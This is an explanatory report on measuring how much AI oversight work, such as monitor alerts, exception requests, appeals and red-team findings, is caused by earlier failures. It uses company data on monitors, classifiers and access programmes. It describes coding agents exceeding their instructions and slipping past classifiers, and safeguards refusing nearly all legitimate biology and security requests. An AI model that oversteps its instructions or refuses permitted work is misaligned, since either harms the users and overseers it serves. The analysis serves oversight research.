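To compare versions fairly, a company has to give them the same test. Anthropic changed its automated jailbreak test before releasing Fable 5.1, removing two tasks, adding seven and upgrading the model that checks for cheating. It then ran the new test on three earlier models. Anthropic found that Fable 5.1 was about as resistant as Fable 5, but overall scores can be similar even when an old weakness has returned and another has disappeared.

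There appears to be no published repeat rate for AI red-teaming, and ordinary software security offers no obvious benchmark. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (2026) cites a 2017 study by Herr, Schneier and Morris on how often people rediscover software vulnerabilities. Independent rediscovery is similar to overlap between two red teams' findings, and a high rate would not mean that fixes had failed.

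## Counting exception requests, appeals and false alarms

A safeguard can also fail by blocking work it should allow. Suppose that after the incident with the contractors, the company adds a rule that blocks every edit an agent makes to the folder that holds the company's access code. An engineer asks the agent to correct a spelling mistake in that folder, and the rule blocks the edit. A reviewer reads the alert and closes it as harmless. The engineer files an exception request, which the security manager approves. A second engineer loses access to the agent after several such blocks, appeals, and gets it back. The rule caused all of this oversight work, even though nobody did anything dangerous.

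Exception requests, appeals and false alarms are easier to find than incident work because most of them arrive through a queue or a form. But it is harder to tell whether an oversight failure caused the work, since a company may have decided to accept some unnecessary blocks in exchange for extra safety.

### Why most alerts can be false

A monitor that rarely makes mistakes can still produce mostly false alarms if the behaviour it looks for is rare. Suppose a company's agents take 10 million actions in a month, and 1,000 of them are harmful. The monitor's detection rate, the fraction of harmful actions it flags, is 95%. Its false-alarm rate, the fraction of harmless actions it flags, is 0.1%. Reviewers then receive:

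true alerts = 1,000 × 95% = 950

false alarms = 9,999,000 × 0.1% = 9,999

share of alerts that are real = 950 ÷ (950 + 9,999) ≈ 8.7%

If each alert takes five minutes to clear, reviewers spend about 830 hours a month on false alarms. The table shows what happens when one of the assumptions changes.

| Change | True alerts | False alarms | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 950 | 9,999 | 8.7% |
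| Detection rate rises to 99% | 990 | 9,999 | 9.0% |
| False-alarm rate falls to 0.01% | 950 | 1,000 | 49% |
| Harmful actions fall to 100 | 95 | 10,000 | 0.9% |

Improving detection barely changes the share of alerts that are real, but lowering the false-alarm rate raises it substantially. In the last row, the agents behave better and the monitor is as accurate as before, yet fewer than one alert in a hundred is real. A team that judged its monitor by that share would wrongly conclude that the monitor had got worse.

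An OpenAI researcher reports in *How we monitor internal coding agents* that the company checks 99.9% of its internal coding traffic with a model that sees everything the agent saw and did, including its chain of thought. More severe cases go to a person within 30 minutes. Across tens of millions of trajectories, which are records of an agent's work on a task, the monitoring produced about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, or at most one per 10,000 trajectories.

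Many of the alerts came from deliberate tests, so this figure is not a false-alarm rate. A monitor that flags a test is working correctly, so reviewing that alert is value demand, and a team should list such alerts separately. The figures also do not show how many harmful actions the monitor missed. It had flagged everything that employees reported independently, but a commenter on the post called this a low bar. The researcher replied that attacking the monitor to find its weaknesses was now a high priority.

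A company can usually lower its false-alarm rate by accepting more missed problems. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives figures for a classifier that decides whether the coding agent may take an action. A fast first stage blocked 8.5% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 from employees' real work. A slower second stage, which reasons about whatever the first one flags, cut this to 0.4%. But the share of dangerous actions that got through rose from 6.6% to 17%, in a set of just 52 real cases where the agent had exceeded its instructions.

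At a rate of 0.4%, 10 million harmless actions would set off 40,000 false alarms. Few of them would need a person's attention, because each block prompts the agent to look for a safer way to do the task, and the agent usually finds one. Claude Code involves the user only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. A team should therefore count a false alarm as an oversight item only when someone has to deal with it, and keep a separate total of those the software handles alone.

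The number of blocks is weak evidence that a classifier is useful. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that about 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto included at least one block, and presents this as evidence that the classifier was "doing real work". But with a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, a session of 26 harmless actions would have about a 10% chance of at least one block. Someone would have to review a sample of Gusto's blocks to find out whether they were justified.

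### Whether a false alarm is failure demand

There is a good case for counting every false alarm as failure demand, because the safeguard wrongly flagged acceptable behaviour and someone had to spend time correcting the mistake. A company that left false alarms out could overload its reviewers with them and still report a low failure share.

The case against counting false alarms as oversight failures is that no classifier separates harmful from harmless behaviour perfectly, so catching real problems means accepting some false alarms. Anthropic accepted many when it launched Claude Fable 5. It set the model's cybersecurity classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, and called these requests a "safety margin". It went further in biology, where it judged that the model could give significant help to someone developing a weapon. According to *Improving Fable 5's biology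 safeguards* (2026), Anthropic knowingly blocked almost all biology questions at launch and passed them to a less capable model. It expected this to frustrate legitimate users, but the alternative was to delay the general release by weeks or months.

About two months later, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules with expert advice and retrained it. In tests, this cut the number of biology requests passed to the other model by about 85%. The earlier blocks were not necessarily failures, since the better classifier did not exist in June. If a student asked Fable 5 to explain a blood test at launch and was blocked, that was part of the plan. If such blocks became common again in September, after Anthropic had learned how to avoid them, the resulting complaints would be failure demand.

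A team can allow for both arguments by setting an accepted error rate, the false-alarm rate that it decides to tolerate before it switches on a rule or classifier. It can then count as follows:

- False alarms within the accepted rate are value demand, reported on a separate line.
- False alarms above the accepted rate are failure demand.
- Repeated requests for the same reason are failure demand, even if the false-alarm rate is within the limit.

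Suppose the company with 10 million actions had accepted a false alarm rate of 0.1%, but its reviewers closed 14,000 alerts as harmless. About 10,000 of these were within the accepted rate, and the other 4,000 count as failure demand. Nobody can identify which alerts make up the 4,000, but the calculation needs only their number. Adding the 950 true alerts gives a total of 14,950, so failure demand is 27% of all alerts. The share would be 94% if every false alarm counted as a failure and zero if none did, so a published figure would mean very little without the rule for which false alarms count.

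The accepted rate of false alarms has to be a number. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* says that the company is still calibrating its safeguards, which may occasionally flag legitimate security work, and that it expects them to affect "only a small portion of traffic". This is a fair warning to customers, but an assessor could not use it to decide when there were too many false alarms. If a company never set a number, the team can calculate the failure share twice, counting all false alarms first as value demand and then as failure demand.

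One overall rate can also hide a safeguard that blocks nearly everything a small group does. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports two independent sets of tests of Fable 5. The testing company Artificial Analysis found that the model handed about 8% of tasks in a general set to a less capable model. Vals AI, another tester, found that it refused nearly 100% of questions on biology and cybersecurity. A company might reasonably accept the 8% rate for its customers as a whole, but it should decide separately what rate to accept for biologists and security staff.

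### Requests for exceptions

Companies that block a whole field of work often offer an access programme, a large-scale form of exception request in which people with a legitimate need apply for looser safeguards. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three tiers. The first covers defensive work, such as analysing malicious software, and individuals can apply with identity documents. The second covers authorised attacks on an organisation's own systems, and applicants must show they are qualified, for instance with a testing accreditation. The third is for teams that test critical systems such as power grids, and Anthropic reviews these applications with the US government.

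The company aims to decide on first-tier applications in two days and second-tier applications in two weeks, although high demand has slowed the second tier. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days. The safeguards may still block some permitted work, even for approved users.

OpenAI has a similar programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, with tiers called Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. If a safeguard unexpectedly blocks clearly defensive work by an approved user, OpenAI asks the user to send its support staff the exact message, the time, the model and a short description of the task, and each report is another oversight item.

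The table shows how a team could code work of this kind, with "wide" again marking failures of design.

| Item | Code | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A security tester applies for access to work that the company restricts on purpose | Value | The programme exists to check who is asking |
| A rejected applicant tries again with a new qualification | Value | There is new evidence to judge |
| A rejected applicant tries again because the form did not ask for a required document | Failure (wide) | A clearer form would have made one application enough |
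| An approved user reports a block on permitted work | Value within the accepted rate, failure above it | Approval reduces false alarms but does not end them |
| A user contacts support a third time about the same error | Failure | An earlier reply should have solved the problem |
| An engineer renews an exception that expires every six months | Value | The company wanted to check again |

*Trusted Access cyber verification error*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, contains an example of the repeated contacts in the fifth row. Users who had already passed verification described an error that stopped them from verifying again. One had contacted support many times and kept getting advice to log out or refresh the browser. A few complaints cannot show how common this is, and neither company appears to have published how many people apply, succeed or have to come back.

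To spot requests with the same cause, the team needs to record the reason for each request, chosen from a short list. Suppose 60 engineers ask for exceptions to the rule about the access folder in three months, and 45 of them are only correcting comments, which do not affect what the code does. As with the defect that reviewers caught a thousand times, requests are failure demand only if they arrive after someone should have removed the cause. If a reasonable process would have changed the rule by the tenth of these 45 requests, the other 35 are failure demand.

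Many blocked users never file a request. Helton's *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* describes how Claude Code refused a security researcher's task. The error message linked to an application form but also suggested switching to an older model. The researcher applied and was approved a few days later, but someone in a hurry might have just switched models. A fall in requests could therefore mean that a rule has improved or that people have learned to avoid it, so the team should compare the number of requests with the number of blocks.

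### What a high approval rate means

If an approver grants nearly every request, the rule may be stopping work that was fine all along, or the approver may have stopped reading the requests. The approval rate alone is not enough to tell which.

Claude Code's permission prompts show how hard it is to tell. The tool used to ask users by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic first reported that users accepted 93% of these prompts, and by August 2026 it put the figure at 97%. Users rejected 39% of the tool's plans for a task. But people may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the higher rejection rate does not prove that they read plans more carefully than prompts.

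Some evidence suggests that the rule fits badly. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a standing rule to allow certain commands without a prompt. Many of these rules were so broad that the agent could run almost any code. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. These users had in effect granted themselves exceptions without making a request that would appear in any record.

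A coding study by Anthropic also provides direct evidence of inattention. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers and did not tell them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, although approving it would not run anything dangerous. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

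The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. It missed only six that the testers caught, so in this study a person checking everything the classifier allowed would have added very little. The testers were not working on their own code and had less to lose than a real user, and Anthropic published the study to explain why it was making the classifier the default. But these limitations don't easily explain such a large gap between the classifier and the testers.

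The experiment shows that people approve dangerous commands, but not how many of the 97% of real requests that were approved should have been refused. To find out, someone has to review a sample of the approved requests again. Suppose the security manager grants 970 of 1,000 exception requests. A second reviewer, who does not know what the manager decided, examines 100 of the approved requests with the same information and enough time to read it. If the second reviewer would have refused only one, the rule is probably too broad. If the second reviewer would have refused 20, the manager is probably approving without looking, and about 190 of the 970 approvals were mistakes.

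If the rule is too broad, the requests themselves are failure demand, and narrowing the rule would remove them. If the approvals are careless, the failure demand comes later, when requests that the manager should have refused lead to incidents. Both problems can occur together, because a rule that mostly stops harmless work gives approvers little reason to read requests closely.

A second review works less well when dangerous requests are very rare. If one approved request in 1,000 is dangerous, a sample of 100 has about a 10% chance of including one. The team can then plant errors, known faults that test whether a check works, as Anthropic did with its altered prompt. It should put some of them late in long sessions, when approvers are likely to be least attentive.

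### What a reversal rate means

The similar figure for appeals is the reversal rate, the share of appealed decisions that reviewers overturn. When a company reverses a decision because it was wrong, the appeal was failure demand, unless the mistake falls within the accepted error rate. When the company upholds the decision, the appeal was usually value demand, since an appeals process exists to hear people who disagree. But if the user appealed only because the original notice did not explain the decision, the appeal was failure demand.

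Anthropic publishes half-yearly figures on appeals against its account bans. The table combines its reports for the first half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2025), the second half of 2025, and the first half of 2026 (Anthropic, 2026).

| Period | Appeals | Bans overturned | Reversal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2025 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

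The reversal rate more than tripled in a year. The company may have banned more people by mistake, its reviewers may have become more lenient, or the mix of cases may have changed. Bans rose from 690,000 in the first half of 2025 to 11.4 million in the first half of 2026. The 2025 report described bans for breaking the usage policy, while the 2026 report also mentions breaches of the terms of service and supported-region rules. If the count now includes more kinds of ban, the two reversal rates are not directly comparable.

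Social media platforms reverse a much larger share of the decisions that people challenge. Under the Digital Services Act, EU users can contest a platform's decision to remove their content or suspend their account. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that users appealed 165 million decisions through the platforms' own procedures and the platforms reversed 30% of them. This rate is for content moderation, so it can't be used to predict the rate at an AI company.

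Even within content moderation, the reversal rate depends heavily on which cases are counted. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers a year of decisions by an independent body that hears disputes with platforms such as Facebook and TikTok. Where its staff could examine the content, they overturned 1,714 platform decisions and upheld 1,193, a reversal rate of 59%. In another 7,378 cases, the platform did not supply the content and the body ruled for the user by default. Including these cases would raise the rate to 88%, but they show a failure to hand over evidence, not that the platform's original decision was wrong.

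A reversal can also mean that a platform was too lenient. The same body overturned 52% of the decisions to remove content that it could examine, and 63% of the decisions to leave content up. An AI company that receives both kinds of complaint should count them separately, because a wrongly blocked user is evidence of a false alarm, while a justified complaint about something the safeguards allowed is evidence of an escape.

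Duplicates also affect the rate. Automattic, which owns the blogging site Tumblr, sorted 8,288 user appeals into 3,488 approved, 3,935 rejected and 865 duplicates. It approved 42% of all appeals, or 47% when duplicates are excluded. As with red-team findings, a team should leave duplicates out of the rate but keep them in the count of oversight items.

A reversal rate doesn't measure how many decisions were wrong overall, because the people who appeal are not a random sample. Someone with a strong case has more reason to appeal, while someone who knows the ban was deserved may open a new account instead. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic received about one appeal for every 29 bans. To estimate how many of the other bans were mistaken, it would have to review a random sample of them. If it checked 1,000 and found five mistakes, the same rate across all 11 million unappealed bans would mean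 about 55,000 mistaken bans missing from the appeal counts, more than the 42,000 bans that Anthropic overturned.

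## Sampling the work and calculating the share

Tracing a single incident can take hours, so a company with thousands of oversight items cannot classify them all. It can classify a random sample and estimate the failure share from that. The arithmetic is simple, but listing all the work and getting two people to classify the same item the same way are harder.

### Drawing the sample

The team first lists every place where oversight work arrives. At an AI company these might include the alert queue, the code-review tool, the incident tracker, red-team reports, exception forms and the appeals inbox. The combined list of items from these places is called the sampling frame. The National Audit Office's *A Practical Guide to Sampling* (2001) warns that every sampling frame has defects, whatever the holder of the data says. Duplicates are likely here, because an alert that turns into an incident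 may have a number in two systems. It should stay on the list twice only if people did separate work under each number.

The team then chooses a window, such as four weeks without a model release, and waits before coding, as the Gloucestershire police did. The simplest way to handle work that crosses the edge of the window is to include every item opened during the window and count all the hours spent on it, even those after the window ends. Coders should flag items that are still open, since the hours counted for them will be too low.

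Next, the team divides the list by type of work and samples each type separately (stratified sampling). The National Audit Office recommends 50 to 100 cases for each group that auditors want to analyse. Stratifying can also make the overall estimate more precise when a few items are much larger than the rest. In an example from the office's guide, auditors estimate the average price of 146 properties from a sample of 50. A simple random sample gives a margin of error of plus or minus 14%, but sampling the properties above and below £50,000 separately cuts it to 5%. Oversight hours may be just as uneven, because one incident can take more time than a hundred alerts.

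Within each type, software should pick the items at random. Taking every 50th item is easier, but it fails if the list has a repeating pattern. For example, if a nightly scan always adds ten alerts in the same order, every 50th alert comes from the same part of the scan.

For a simple random sample, the number of items needed is:

n = z² × p × (1 − p) ÷ E²

Here *p* is the expected failure share, *E* is the acceptable margin of error, and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence, which means that about 95 in 100 such samples would give a range containing the true share. For a share of 30% and a margin of 5 percentage points:

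1.96² × 0.3 × 0.7 ÷ 0.05² ≈ 323 items

A team with no idea of its failure share should assume 50%, which requires 384 items. A narrower margin requires a much larger sample. At a 30% share, a margin of 2 points takes 2,017 items. The size of the whole list hardly matters unless the sample is more than about 5% of it. For example, a team sampling from a list of 6,000 needs about 307 items instead of 323.

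### Coding each item twice

Two people should code every sampled item without seeing each other's answers. Before they discuss any differences, the team measures how often they agree. Suppose they code 100 items as follows:

| | Second coder: failure | Second coder: value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First coder: failure | 24 | 6 | 30 |
| First coder: value | 10 | 60 | 70 |
| Total | 34 | 66 | 100 |

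They agree on 84 items, but they would sometimes agree even if they were guessing. The first coder chooses "failure" 30% of the time and the second 34%. If their choices were unrelated, they would agree on "failure" for 0.30 × 0.34 = 10.2% of items and on "value" for 0.70 × 0.66 = 46.2%, a total of 56.4%. Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for this chance agreement:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

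κ = (0.84 − 0.564) ÷ (1 − 0.564) ≈ 0.63

A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. McHugh, in a 2012 guide for health researchers, treats anything below 0.60 as inadequate, so these coders' agreement is barely adequate. The estimate is also imprecise, because with 100 items its 95% range is about 0.47 to 0.80.

McHugh advises comparing at least 30 items and reporting the percentage of agreement alongside kappa, because the two can differ widely. In one laboratory study McHugh cites, people and a machine agreed on 94.2% of samples, yet kappa was only 0.555. This can happen when one category is rare, since two coders who nearly always choose the common category will agree most of the time by chance.

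Medical research suggests that coders will find it harder to agree on whether a failure was avoidable than on whether something went wrong. In *Adverse event detection by medical record review is reproducible* (Klein, Rennenberg and colleagues, 2018), a Dutch hospital committee reviewed the records of 50 deceased patients a second time, without access to its earlier verdicts. Agreement (kappa) was 0.64 on whether medical care had harmed the patient, but 0.32 on whether the harm was potentially preventable. When a different specialist examined the record the second time, kappa for preventability was 0.03, although this figure rests on very few cases.

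Klein and colleagues suspect that the committee lacked a clear definition of "preventable", but a written definition may not be enough. In *Methods for evaluating adverse drug event preventability in emergency department patients*, clinicians used three written methods to judge 1,356 cases. Agreement between clinicians (kappa) was 0.53 to 0.55 for every method. The methods gave almost identical results, so the choice of clinician seems to have mattered more than the choice of method. A team coding oversight work should test its rule on a trial batch and expect to need more training.

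Coders can settle many differences by looking at the evidence together. *A framework to assess patient-reported adverse outcomes arising during hospitalization* (Okoniewska, Santana et al., 2016) describes three Canadian doctors who worked in pairs to judge whether patients' problems after a hospital stay were due to the care they received. Kappa rose from 0.14–0.33 to 0.62–0.76 after the pairs discussed and re-rated cases. A third doctor decided the 30 of 369 cases on which a pair still disagreed.

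The team should publish the kappa from before the discussion, because the later figure partly reflects colleagues persuading each other. Klein and colleagues cite a study by Hofer and colleagues in which discussion between reviewers raised kappa only from 0.36 to 0.40. A second pair could code part of the sample from scratch to test whether the settled codes are reproducible.

Perfect agreement between coders would not prove that the codes are right. If both coders mistake the same 10% of value items for failures and the same 10% of failures for value items, a true failure share of 30% will appear as 34%, however large the sample. Including some items whose causes are already known would help reveal such errors.

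### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. A company records 6,000 oversight items in its window and samples 100 of each type.

| Type | Items | Hours per item | Total hours | Failure share in sample | Failure items | Failure hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 4,000 | 0.25 | 1,000 | 15% | 600 | 150 |
| Exception requests | 1,200 | 0.5 | 600 | 60% | 720 | 360 |
| Red-team findings | 300 | 8 | 2,400 | 30% | 90 | 720 |
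| Incident tasks | 500 | 6 | 3,000 | 70% | 350 | 2,100 |
| Total | 6,000 | | 7,000 | | 1,760 | 3,330 |

The coders found 175 failures among the 400 sampled items, or 44%. That is not the company's failure share, because the sample contains as many incident tasks as alerts, while the company handles eight times as many alerts. The team has to apply each type's percentage to all the items of that type, and then add up the results:

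failure share by items = 1,760 ÷ 6,000 ≈ 29%

failure share by hours = 3,330 ÷ 7,000 ≈ 48%

Incident tasks explain most of the difference. They make up 8% of the items but 43% of the hours, and most of them are failure demand. The share by items better reflects how often staff encounter failure demand, while the share by hours better reflects how much oversight capacity it uses.

The margin of error for either share is:

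margin = 1.96 × √(sum over types of W² × p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

For each type, *W* is its share of all items or hours, *p* is the failure share in its sample, and *n* is the number sampled. Both shares have a margin of about 5 points, so the range is 24% to 34% by items and 42% to 53% by hours.

Sampling equal numbers of each type is a compromise, because most of the uncertainty in the share by items comes from the alerts, while most of it in the share by hours comes from the findings and incident tasks. If the team instead sampled 40 alerts, 40 exception requests, 140 findings and 180 incident tasks, the margin by hours would fall to 4.4 points, but the margin by items would rise to 8 points.

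These calculations assume that the coders make no mistakes, no item is "undetermined", and all the time spent on a failure item is extra work. They also assume that every item of a given type takes the same time. If the incident tasks caused by failures instead take 8 hours each and the others take 80 minutes, the total for incident tasks is still 3,000 hours, but the failure share by hours rises from 48% to 58%. The team should therefore use the actual needed and extra hours for each sampled item instead of an average for the type.

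The margin is also valid only if the sampled items are unrelated, but tasks from the same incident often have the same cause. If the 100 incident tasks came from 20 incidents of five tasks each, and the codes within an incident had a correlation of 0.5, the tasks would provide about as much information as 33 unrelated ones. The margin by hours would then be 7.5 points.

Finally, the example includes no routine code reviews. If the company also spent 3,000 hours on them and 5% of that time was failure demand, its failure share by hours would be 35%. Two companies can compare their shares only if their lists cover the same kinds of work.

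### Measuring the hours

Tickets often show when someone opened and closed an item, but not how long anyone worked on it. Metric #8 from Chan and colleagues, researcher time allocation, could help measure that time. They propose software in which an AI system views a researcher's screen and sorts the activity into categories such as writing code, running experiments, reviewing AI outputs and debugging them. The company would report the mean and median percentage of time researchers spend on each activity.

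For failure demand, the mean is more useful than the median. If one engineer in ten spends the whole month on an incident and the others spend no time on it, the median is zero but the mean is 10%. The team also needs total hours, because an average of people's percentages gives someone who works ten hours a week as much weight as someone who works forty.

Coders would still have to classify the work. Chan and colleagues also note that the software would miss thinking done away from the computer and would not measure mental effort. For example, it could record twenty minutes for both a tired reviewer and an alert one.

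Tracking what is on people's screens also raises privacy concerns, which Chan and colleagues list among the problems a company would have to solve first. A company could store only the daily total for each category, delete the screen data, and report results only for groups. It should also rule out using the data to judge individual performance, because staff might otherwise avoid recording the time they spend repairing their own mistakes.

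Asking volunteers at random moments what they are doing is less intrusive and can also reveal work that never enters a ticket system. Suppose 20 people answer two questions a day for ten working days, and 40 of their 400 answers describe oversight work without a ticket. This would mean they spent about 10% of their time on it, or 160 of their 1,600 working hours. If they also note what led to the work, coders can classify it as a separate type.

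Much of this unrecorded work may come from people asking for updates. Morris and Walley describe a two-week sample of calls to another English force, Cheshire Constabulary, in which 13% were requests for an update.

### A separate total for automated reviews

Automated reviews need their own total because in a combined total they would far outnumber items of human work, as in Anthropic's transcript search. If the company in the worked example also counted 10 million monitor checks as items, its failure share would fall from 29% to about 0.02%.

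For automated reviews, the company can report the total computing used for oversight and the part that earlier failures caused, such as rerunning an invalid evaluation. Converting these reviews into hours would not solve the problem, because an hour of computing has no fixed equivalent in human attention. Metric #12 from Chan and colleagues, which tracks how a company divides its computing among research activities, could supply the total if oversight had its own category.

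Separate totals also help explain why the failure share has risen when the only cause is that a company automated some first-time reviews. Suppose it automates 3,500 of the 4,000 alert reviews, and the remaining 500 have the same failure share as before. Staff hours fall from 7,000 to 6,125, the failure share of those hours rises from 48% to 52%, and the total for automated reviews increases.

### Snapshots and continuous tracking

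Seddon objected to the government's detailed advice to English councils on sample sizes. He wrote that failure demand "is not a sampling problem", because managers need to learn which failures are predictable. They do this by studying demand over time until they can forecast it, and by finding out what in the design of the work causes it.

A team that wants to know whether failure demand takes up a tenth of its time or half of it needs an estimate, and it can get one from a sample with little work. A precise percentage does not identify causes, as Seddon points out, but if the coders record the cause and date of each failure, the team can also use the same sample to look for patterns.

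Coding everything continuously would take a lot of time. If two people each spend 20 minutes on every one of the 400 items in the worked example, they need about 270 hours, or 4% of the 7,000 hours being examined. Morris and Walley warn that this kind of analysis uses a lot of resources when an organisation lacks suitable records. They also report that periodic assessment brought much greater benefits than continuous assessment.

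Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays state benefits, took a snapshot of its customer contacts each year. According to DWP's *DSO 7*, about 64% of contacts in 2009 were necessary to meet the customer's need. This was in line with the 2008 survey, even though job centres had more work and many inexperienced staff. However, two annual surveys cannot show whether the share rose and fell in between.

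A team can combine the two approaches by counting items and hours continuously, which takes little judgement, and coding a random sample of 25 items each week. After 13 weeks it would have 325 coded items, enough for a margin of error of about 5 percentage points if the share is 30%. The margin for a single week's 25 items is about 18 points, so one week's result is weak evidence on its own.

### Language models as coders

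A language model could code far more items than people can. *Agreement Is Not Quality* (Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues, 2026) tested five models and three trained people on 2,560 messages that teachers had sent to an AI platform, all using the same list of 72 codes. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap in codes averaged 0.52 between two people and 0.30 between a model and a person.

The models did worse by the usual standard. An education expert then compared pairs of answers without knowing whether people or models had produced them, and preferred the people's answers 51.5% of the time and the models' 48.5%, a difference that chance could easily explain. For several codes, the people had agreed with each other on an interpretation that the expert rejected in favour of the models'.

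The study relied on a single expert, and its coders only had to interpret messages, whereas coding an oversight item can also require finding old logs or asking a reviewer what happened. A model judging an AI monitor's work might miss the same faults the monitor missed, especially if both are versions of the same model.

A model can repeat such errors, so a second run is no substitute for a human coder, even when the two runs agree closely. When Liu and colleagues ran four of the models again, kappa between the two runs was at least 0.87.

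A company could let a model code every item and use people to correct the total. Suppose a model marks 2,000 of the 6,000 items as failure demand. People then code a random 100 of these, without seeing the model's answers, and confirm 80. They also code 100 of the other 4,000 and find five failures that the model missed. The corrected estimate is:

2,000 × 80% + 4,000 × 5% = 1,800 items, or 30%

The team should repeat the human check in each period, because the model's error rates may change with the mix of work. If the team switches to a new model, it should also run that model on the old sample to see how much of any change in the results comes from the switch.

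### Failures that surface after the window closes

A reviewer may approve a faulty change during the window, and the fault may cause an incident a year later. The incident work counts toward the window in which the company opened the incident, so a low failure share in one window is not evidence that the checks in that window worked well.

New evidence can also change the codes of items already in the sample. Staff might treat an alert as a new problem and learn months later that it came from a repair that an earlier reviewer should have rejected. If this happened to 3 of the 100 sampled alerts in the worked example, the failure share for alerts would rise from 15% to 18%. Each sampled alert represents 40 alerts, so this would add 120 failure items and raise the overall share by items from 29% to 31%.

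The Canadian researchers looked for late problems by phoning patients a month after they left hospital. Of the 1,347 patients they interviewed, 469 reported a new or worse symptom or another bad outcome. The doctors reviewed 369 of these cases and attributed 29 to medical care. An AI team could similarly ask the engineers and users affected by a sampled item, one month and six months later, whether anything had gone wrong. It could then publish the revised share next to the original, with both dates.

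## Testing whether oversight scales badly

A company can test whether oversight gets harder as it uses more AI, or more capable AI, if it has estimated its failure share for several periods. It also needs to know its total oversight work, how fast that work is growing, and what fraction of its escapes it finds. The share alone is not enough because it can rise when the checks are no worse than before, and it can stay flat while oversight work grows faster than the staff.

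### How returning work adds up

The return rate, *r*, is the average number of later oversight items that each handled item causes. If a company starts with *V* items of value demand, they cause *rV* further items, which cause *r*²*V* more, and so on. As long as *r* is below 1, these add up to a finite total load, *L*:

L = V + rV + r²V + … = V ÷ (1 − r)

With 1,000 items of value demand a month and a return rate (*r*) of 0.3, the total load is 1,000 ÷ 0.7, or about 1,429 items. About 429 of these, or 30%, are failure demand. The failure share equals the return rate in a steady state, when value demand and the return rate are constant from month to month. If *r* reached 1, the load would never stop growing. The formula also works in hours, with *r* as the number of later hours that each hour of work causes.

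Oversight scales badly if total load grows faster than value demand. The table shows two companies over three doublings of value demand. One has a constant failure share of 30%, while the other's share rises by ten percentage points with each doubling.

| Value demand | Load with a constant 30% share | Rising share | Load with the rising share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,429 | 30% | 1,429 |
| 2,000 | 2,857 | 40% | 3,333 |
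| 4,000 | 5,714 | 50% | 8,000 |
| 8,000 | 11,429 | 60% | 20,000 |

The elasticity of load expresses the difference as one number:

elasticity = ln(final load ÷ initial load) ÷ ln(final value demand ÷ initial value demand)

An elasticity of 1 means that load and value demand grow by the same percentage, as they do with the constant share. With the rising share, load grows 14-fold while value demand grows 8-fold, so the elasticity is ln 14 ÷ ln 8, or about 1.27. Each 1% increase in value demand then adds roughly 1.27% to the load. A rise in the share also adds more to the load when the share is already high. At the same level of value demand, going from 30% to 40% adds 17% to the load, but going from 60% to 70% adds 33%.

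An elasticity of 1 does not guarantee that the staff can cope. If the company with the constant share can handle 5,000 items a month, it runs out of capacity when value demand reaches 3,500. Its checks are as good as ever, but it has too few people for the amount of AI it uses, and this shortage does not show up in its failure share.

Capacity also depends on expertise, so a company should calculate it separately for each group of specialists. The outside review described in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* took about four person-months. Three people with that expertise could complete at most nine such reviews a year, and employing more code reviewers would not raise that limit.

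### How overload can raise the return rate

Reviewers with too much to do may check each item less carefully, so that more faults get through and come back as new work. The return rate then depends on the load. Suppose a team can handle 1,000 items a month, and its return rate is:

r = 0.2 + 0.5 × L ÷ 1,000

The rate is close to 0.2 when the team has little to do and reaches 0.7 when it is fully occupied. In a steady state, value demand must equal the part of the load that is not returning work:

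V = L × (1 − r) = L × (0.8 − 0.5 × L ÷ 1,000)

The right-hand side reaches its maximum of 320 when the load is 800, so no steady state exists if value demand exceeds 320. If the return rate had stayed at 0.2, the same team could have handled 800 items of value demand.

| Value demand | Load if the return rate stays at 0.2 | Load if the return rate rises with load | Failure share if the return rate rises |
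|---|---|---|---|
| 160 | 200 | 234 | 32% |
| 240 | 300 | 400 | 40% |
| 300 | 375 | 600 | 50% |
| 320 | 400 | 800 | 60% |
| 330 | 413 | Keeps growing | Keeps growing |

Near the threshold, a small increase in value demand has a large effect on the load. Going from 300 to 320 items of value demand adds 200 items to the load. Beyond the threshold, oversight can decline slowly enough to miss. If value demand rises from 300 to 330 items and each return arrives a month after the failure, the load takes 27 months to reach the team's capacity. For most of a year in the middle of that period, the load grows by only 10 or 11 items a month, which managers could mistake for ordinary variation.

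A temporary surge can also leave the team unable to recover. With value demand at 300, the load settles at 600 if it starts below 1,000. If a major incident pushes it above 1,000, it keeps rising after the incident is over.

The figure of 0.5 in the equation is an assumption, but the underlying mechanism is familiar from queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines. Yom-Tov and Mandelbaum (2014), in *Erlang-R*, modelled a hospital emergency ward where each patient whom a doctor has seen will need the doctor again with probability *p*. van Leeuwaarden, Mathijsen and colleagues (2016), in *The restricted Erlang-R Queue*, give the resulting load on the staff as:

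load = λ ÷ ((1 − p) × μ)

Here λ is the number of new patients per hour and μ is the number of consultations one doctor can complete per hour. This is the load formula above, with work measured in staff time. However, many patients in an emergency ward return to the doctor as part of ordinary care, such as when the doctor needs to see an X-ray. In the oversight formula, *r* includes only the returns that a failure caused.

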